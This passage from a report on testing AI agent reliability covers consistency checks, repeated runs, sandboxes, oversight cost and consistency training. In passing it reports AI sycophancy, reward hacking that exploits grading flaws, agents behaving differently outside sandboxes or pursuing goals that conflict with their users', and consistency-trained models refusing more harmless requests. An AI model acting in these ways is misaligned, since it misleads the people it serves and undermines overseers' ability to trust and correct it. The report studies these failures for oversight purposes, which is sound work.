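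Ye and colleagues conclude that faults mainly reduce consistency and leave peak capability almost intact. This pattern is partly due to how the two measures are calculated, since an ordinary decline in the success rate can also produce it. If an agent's chance of success on a task drops from 95% to 85%, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) stays above 99%, while the chance that all three succeed (pass^3) falls from 86% to 61%.

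The scoring may also exaggerate the fall. A fifth of each score measures recovery from faults, and agents get full marks for this when no fault occurs. An agent that satisfies 75% of a task's requirements scores 0.80 if no faults occur, but 0.60 if faults occur and it recovers from none of them. Since the pass mark is 0.75, the second run counts as a failure even though the agent satisfied the same share of the requirements.

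For an agent that sends money, the measure that matters is pass^3, the share of tasks it passes in all three attempts. Newer models still score lower on pass^3 than on pass@3, the share passed at least once. Without faults, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.3% of the tasks at least once but only 75.2% all three times.

Retrying a call does not help when the service works properly but returns misleading information. In one *Claw-Eval* task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people with that surname. Nine of 14 models scored zero in all three trials because they wrote to one of the Zhangs without asking which was meant. In another task, the to-do list conflicts with the calendar, and no model passed any trial. These failures are consistent, so comparing runs would not have exposed them.

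### Summaries that change investment decisions

In many workflows, one model summarizes information and another acts on the summary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using 300 sections of quarterly filings and 297 earnings-call transcripts from large US companies. A model summarized each document in a fixed number of bullet points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish (roughly sell, hold or buy). Each judgment combined three runs.

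The researchers first had the same models reread the full documents, to see how often decisions changed without a summary.

| What the deciding model read | Changed decisions, filings | Changed decisions, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary told to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Plain summaries changed decisions more than four times as often as rereading did. With filings, the main reason seems to be that the summaries leave out context. Caveats, comparisons and similar details made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed decisions, while adding the same number of other facts reversed 16% to 19%.

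A changed decision may be no worse, since a model may also misjudge a case when it reads the full document. But plain summaries also reduced the accuracy of a commercial system that forecasts stock returns, which suggests they lost useful information.

The deciding models' consistency was a poor predictor of how often summaries would change their decisions. In *Flippin' heck*, an article about the study, Klement (2026) reports that Gemini changed about 11% of its decisions on rereading filings. The average of 7.0% implies about 3% for Claude. Yet plain summaries changed 33.0% of Gemini's decisions and 29.9% of Claude's. With earnings calls, Claude was again steadier on rereading, but the summaries changed slightly more of its decisions than of Gemini's. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, but here a low rate of change at one step did not mean a low rate across the whole workflow.

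Asking a model a simple question about a document would not reveal this kind of problem either. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) kept the information about a company fixed and added up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated text. Models could still find a risk disclosure accurately when asked, but its influence on their investment judgments fell to the level of random noise.

### Success and task length

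In 2025, the evaluation group METR found that models completed nearly all tasks that take a skilled person less than about four minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours, as *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) recounts. Models can now do much longer tasks, but they still tend to succeed less often as tasks get longer. Researchers disagree about whether simple compounding explains the shape of this decline.

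Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps in tasks given to nine mostly older models. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task type, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden drop. Other results in the study don't fit a constant rate. On long tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. On a task that required following a chain of links, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run with four links and in 87% of runs with eight. A constant failure rate would predict success in about 76% of runs with sixteen links, but the model succeeded in 13%.

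Shortening the text the model had to carry forward made the decline steeper, so input length alone doesn't explain it. But the tasks were synthetic, and Mittal's projections for real benchmarks don't follow from the formula. A per-step success rate of 0.61 implies 2% success over eight steps, not Mittal's 42%.

In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), average success across ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones. Some models declined faster than they would have with a constant chance of error per step. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so at a constant error rate it would complete 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22%. The paper attributes the difference to agents persisting in their errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the prediction already treats any error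 as fatal. The chance of a first error at each step must also have been higher on the longer tasks, perhaps because their steps were harder.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that assuming errors compound independently from step to step is a useful baseline but not an established law. It describes runs that tend either to go well or to fail badly, for reasons researchers can't yet predict.

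None of these studies tested whether variation in a model's choices at each step predicted how fast its success fell. The closest evidence is from *Last Step Matters*, which suggests that stated confidence and token probabilities were poor early warnings of failure in research tasks of up to 80 tool calls because agents often abandon one line of search for another. On one benchmark, agents changed direction an average of 8.5 times per run. The correlation between an agent's confidence and its eventual success was below 0.15 before the last change and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

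Disagreement between finished runs was more informative. For two models on three benchmarks, how much eight final answers varied in meaning predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. This supports the claim that inconsistency predicts task failure, but a company would have to pay for eight complete runs to get the warning.

Even a perfect measure of inconsistency at each step would not show how often an agent corrects its errors. In the first table of this section, agents with the same 1% error rate per step succeed in 37% to 91% of 100-step runs, depending on what happens after an error. A company could measure correction directly by planting a wrong order number partway through a refund in a simulated shop and counting how often the agent fixes it before paying.

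## Whether consistency tests can serve as a cheap proxy in oversight

Measuring how often an agent corrects its errors requires knowing the right outcome of every task. A consistency test needs no answer key, so it is a tempting proxy, an easy measurement that stands in for a difficult or impossible one. A company could use it to screen a model before deployment, to hold each action until several runs agree, or to spot changes after a model update.

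### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Consistency tests are most appealing for tasks on which models outperform the people who supervise them. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people who can't judge a single answer may still know how several answers should relate. Each of their rules specifies how the correct answers must be related when the inputs are related in a certain way. When a model breaks a rule, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the rule doesn't show which one.

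One test used Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays above human level. No person can say exactly how good a complicated position is, but any amateur knows that rotating the board doesn't change the position's value if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The engine scores positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Across 200,000 such positions, rotating or mirroring the board changed the score by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had played it.

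In another test, researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 criminal suspects should get bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. Hardly anyone would defend that pair of decisions, even though lawyers may disagree about who deserves bail.

Rules about how answers to related cases should differ can also expose mistakes that an agent repeats every time, which comparing identical runs can't. For example, an agent might refund the full price in cash even when a voucher paid for part of the order. If a company submits two orders that differ only in whether a voucher was used, the cash refunds should differ, but this agent will refund the same amount for both. However, the company can only write this test if someone thinks of vouchers beforehand.

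Passing consistency checks proves little, as Fluri and colleagues emphasize. They tested a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. A company that tries only random rewordings may therefore miss failures that a more determined tester would find.

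### What each use involves

A company can screen a model by running it repeatedly on a fixed set of questions, or on agent tasks in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the real system, where actions have no outside effects), with each question or task worded several ways. Running each of 100 tasks five times in its original wording and once in each of five rewordings takes 1,000 runs. Mehta puts the price of three HotpotQA runs at $0.03 to $0.15, so 1,000 runs of that kind would cost $10 to $50, though longer tasks cost more.

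Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot to production. They would require more of agents that act alone than of assistants whose work a person approves. A low consistency score is a good reason to reject an agent that would handle refunds, but a high score isn't enough to approve one, since the agent may be consistently wrong. Simple questions are the cheapest form of screening but also the least justified, because nobody has established that consistency on them predicts reliability in high-stakes agent tasks.

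A company can run the agent several times on every live request and hold the action for a person to review if the runs disagree. With three runs, this triples the computing cost for as long as the agent is in use, and it delays every customer. The reviewers' time is probably the larger cost, since this filter sent 35% to 46% of questions to a person in Mehta's simulations.

To spot changes in an agent's behavior, a company keeps a set of tasks and runs them on the old and new versions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, prompt or tools change, and that a company should then retest whatever the change affects. Comparing decisions task by task shows more than comparing success rates, which can stay the same even when different tasks fail.

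The comparison needs a baseline, because an agent may make different decisions on the same task even without an update. Suppose two runs of the old version give different decisions on 5% of 200 tasks. About 10 decisions would differ by chance, and even 16 would not be surprising. If the new version changes 30 decisions, a person can read those 30 cases and decide whether to release the update.

Spotting changes is the least demanding of the three uses of a consistency test. The test only has to show that behavior has changed, and a person then judges whether the change is an improvement. The test still misses any mistake that both versions make.

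### A thousand tasks

Mehta's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much a warning based on disagreement helps a reviewer. Mehta scored the warning against the most common answer in ten runs. That answer was correct for 83.5% of the HotpotQA questions, slightly more often than the answer from a single run, so about 165 in 1,000 tasks would have a wrong answer.

The warning flags 63.6% of the wrong answers, or about 105, and misses the other 60. Only 23.9% of the tasks it flags have a wrong answer, so a reviewer would have to check about 440 flagged tasks to find those 105 (105 / 0.239). A reviewer who checked 440 tasks at random would find about 73 wrong answers (440 × 0.165), or 32 fewer.

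The table applies the same calculation to all four models, using Mehta's published rates.

| Model | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Tasks flagged | Wrong answers caught | Caught by checking as many at random | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 165 | 440 | 105 | 73 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 195 | 310 | 110 | 60 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 220 | 245 | 110 | 54 | 110 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 285 | 215 | 155 | 61 | 130 |

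The warning helps least with Claude, the most accurate model, and most with Gemini, the least accurate. Across the models, 11% to 17% of answers are wrong on the tasks it doesn't flag. A company could use it to decide which answers to check first, but not which to leave unchecked.

Even for Claude, the warning could be worth paying for. Without it, a reviewer would have to check about 636 random tasks to find 105 wrong answers, so the warning saves nearly 200 reviews. It requires nine extra runs per task, which at Mehta's prices cost $90 to $450 for 1,000 tasks, or about $0.50 to $2.30 per review saved. Checking an answer against several documents would usually cost more than that in wages. The result could easily be different for coding agents, whose runs are much longer.

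### Actions that can't be repeated

Testers can safely have an agent repeat a document search ten times, but repeating a refund could pay the customer more than once. Repetition can also distort the measurement. Mehta's analysis assumes independent runs, and Mehta notes that this assumption fails if earlier runs modify the database. For example, if the first run pays a refund, the second may find the order already refunded and correctly decline to pay. The runs would then disagree even though the agent was never uncertain.

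One solution is a sandbox that returns to the same starting state before each run. For a shop, this means copying the orders and payment records and simulating the customer's replies. Such a sandbox is harder to build for an agent with access to email and the web, because much of what it sees depends on other people.

The other solution is to stop each run before it acts and compare the plans. This is cheaper, but a plan drawn up at the start leaves out whatever the agent learns later, and failing runs often look normal until late in the task. A shop could instead let each run look up the order and the policy, since lookups change nothing, and then compare the customer, order and amount each run proposes just before payment. A task with several irreversible actions would need a separate comparison before each one.

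An agent may behave consistently in a sandbox but differently elsewhere, and agreement between test runs can't rule this out. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can also earn high reliability scores while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. Companies therefore need records of what the agent does in real use, however well it did in the sandbox.

### Rare disasters

Screening can show that a disaster is very unlikely only if it includes many runs. If each run has an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of n runs without a disaster is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a given value, a company needs n clean runs, with n large enough that (1 − p)^n is at most 5% when p equals that value.

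| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs if none fail, and about 4,700 if one does. The runs must also resemble real work. Repeating 30 tasks a hundred times gives much weaker evidence than running 3,000 different tasks, because the agent may always fail on a kind of request that is missing from the 30. Someone also has to check that each run succeeded, because runs can agree and still be wrong.

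Warnings also become less efficient as failures become rarer. Claude's warning flagged about 40% of the questions Claude answered correctly. If the same rates held for an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks, a reviewer would have to check about 630 flagged tasks for each failure found.

Holding an action until runs agree is better suited to catching rare, random errors. Suppose each run has an independent 0.1% chance of choosing the wrong customer. All three runs would then agree on the same wrong customer at most once in a billion requests, on average. The shop gets this protection without measuring the failure rate first.

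However, that figure is correct only if the runs fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimates how often they all fail. For example, if two customers have the same name, all three runs may pick the wrong one for the same reason.

### Raising agreement without raising accuracy

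Once a consistency score affects which agents a company buys or deploys, developers have a reason to raise it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimizing reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create false confidence. The easiest way to raise a consistency score without fixing those failures is to lower the temperature. In Mehta's test of 20 questions, Llama, Claude and Gemini became more consistent at temperature zero but no more accurate. Llama's average number of distinct action sequences fell from 3.3 to 2.3, while its accuracy stayed at 82%. However, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by nine points at temperature zero.

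Sampling settings that don't take effect can also inflate agreement. At first, Gemini 3 Pro took identical actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7. Mehta found that the service didn't fully apply the temperature unless the request also changed a second sampling setting. With that corrected, the model averaged 3.2 distinct action sequences per question. Before comparing models, or two versions of one model, a company should therefore check that the sampling settings match those it will use in deployment and that they take effect.

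### Training models to be consistent

Developers can also benefit from training for consistency directly. The main aim so far has been to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, recorded a model's answer to a plain question, then trained the model to give the same answer when the question came with a user's wrong suggestion. The method needs no answer key because the model's own answer to the plain question is the training target.

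After this training, Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested wrong answer 79.5% of the time, up from 67.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 86.0% to 89.2%. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the same approach reduced the share Gemini fulfilled from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious, answering 73.1% of one set, down from 98.1%.

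A later method improves on this by training the model on responses it generates during training instead of a fixed set recorded beforehand. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested it on three models in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. It cut the average rate at which the models adopted a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while training on fixed responses cut it to 11.2%. It also largely avoided the older method's harm to some models' abilities, which included a 28-point drop on a mathematics test.

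These training methods work when a model already behaves well on the plain question. If the model answers that question wrongly, they can't correct the answer and may reinforce it. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the training could make a model consistently unsafe, and they filtered their data to avoid this.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested how consistency training affects models that already behave badly. They trained open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in how often models displayed two of these faults. Of the two methods shown, one matches the model's answers, as described above, and the other matches its internal state.

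| Fault | Matching answers | Matching internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that the difference comes from how stable each fault is. The reward hacking took many forms, whereas the sycophantic models praised and agreed with the user in much the same way each time. Those models were already sycophantic before the consistency training, so their answers to plain prompts often contained the fault the training was meant to remove.

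The risk may be smaller for finished products. When other consistency methods were compared on Llama 3.1 models, sycophancy rose by about 20 points in the base versions but hardly changed in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The faults were also artificial, and the study did not test models that deceive their overseers. Still, it shows that training for consistency can make a model worse in a way a consistency score would not reveal.

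Even when consistency training succeeds, it may not teach a model to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four methods on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but correct suggestions lost about as much influence, so the models had learned to give suggestions in general less weight. An agent trained this way could ignore a customer who correctly points out a mistake.

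The improvement also depended on where the suggestion appeared. During training, it always came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of its harmful influence. An evaluator who tested only with wrong suggestions placed before the question would have missed both problems.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that developers should train for consistency much more widely, because many failures become visible only when someone compares a model's responses to related inputs. They propose combining it with an ordinary training objective that rewards correct or desirable answers. In simplified form, training maximizes

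accuracy score + λ × consistency score,

where the consistency score is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. With the second term alone, an agent that rejects every refund gets the best possible score. The first term penalizes it for each valid claim it rejects.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it requires correct answers or some other trustworthy reward. These are scarcest on tasks that nobody can grade, which are also the tasks where consistency tests are most attractive.

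A good consistency score is weaker evidence of reliability after a model has been trained for consistency. Different checks might still be informative, since improvement on one doesn't necessarily spread to others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, large contradictions between opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but contradictions between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A company could therefore keep some kinds of check out of training and use them only for evaluation. Africa and Mani recommend looking for harmful behavior after consistency training as well as before it.

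### What official guidance says about repeated tests

Official guidance on testing agents is still developing in the United States and Singapore. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026, on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations of language models. In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability, which they described as directly relevant to the draft.

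A companion report from NIST, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to separate the sources of variation in results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to Future Ethics' summary, these statistical models can account for both differences between questions and inconsistency when a language model answers the same question repeatedly. This would help an evaluator measure repeat consistency and report accuracy with a realistic margin of error, but it would not by itself show whether that consistency predicts failure in agent tasks.

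NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes agent evaluations from its best-practice document, though it considers many of the practices applicable to them. On agent-specific matters, including reliability and sandbox setup, it refers readers to other sources, among them the NIST draft, a METR protocol and the study by Rabanser and colleagues. That study contains the Princeton metrics, which include both repeated runs and reworded instructions.

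Singapore has a governance framework specifically for AI agents. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls the framework a living document and says that IMDA, a government agency, is developing guidelines for testing agents. According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, the framework advises companies to test before deployment, across varied datasets, whether agents complete tasks, follow policies and use tools accurately. It says companies should then introduce agents gradually and monitor them continuously.

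Under the framework, companies should also define points at which a person must approve an action, especially an irreversible one such as a payment, according to Fintech News Singapore. This rule depends on what the action could do, not on whether the agent seems uncertain. It would therefore apply to a large refund even if every run had proposed the same amount, which is when a consistency test is least useful.

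### One check among several

A consistency test is most useful alongside checks that fail in different ways. Comparing runs catches guesses and random slips. Rules about related cases, like the pair of orders that differ only in a voucher, catch some repeated mistakes, and human approval limits the damage from irreversible actions. Rabanser and colleagues also want reliability tests to complement human oversight and monitoring, and they worry that companies will treat a good score as sufficient reason to deploy.

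Companies also need to decide how to divide their reviewers' time between flagged and unflagged answers. Suppose a reviewer can check 440 of Claude's 1,000 answers. Checking only the 440 flagged answers would find about 105 errors but give no information about the 560 unflagged ones. Checking 340 flagged answers and 100 random unflagged ones would find about 92 errors on average.

In return for those 13 errors, the company could estimate how often unflagged answers are wrong (about 11%, with a margin of roughly six points). The random sample could also uncover a mistake that a refund agent makes on every run, such as ignoring vouchers. Fixing that mistake could prevent far more than 13 wrong refunds.
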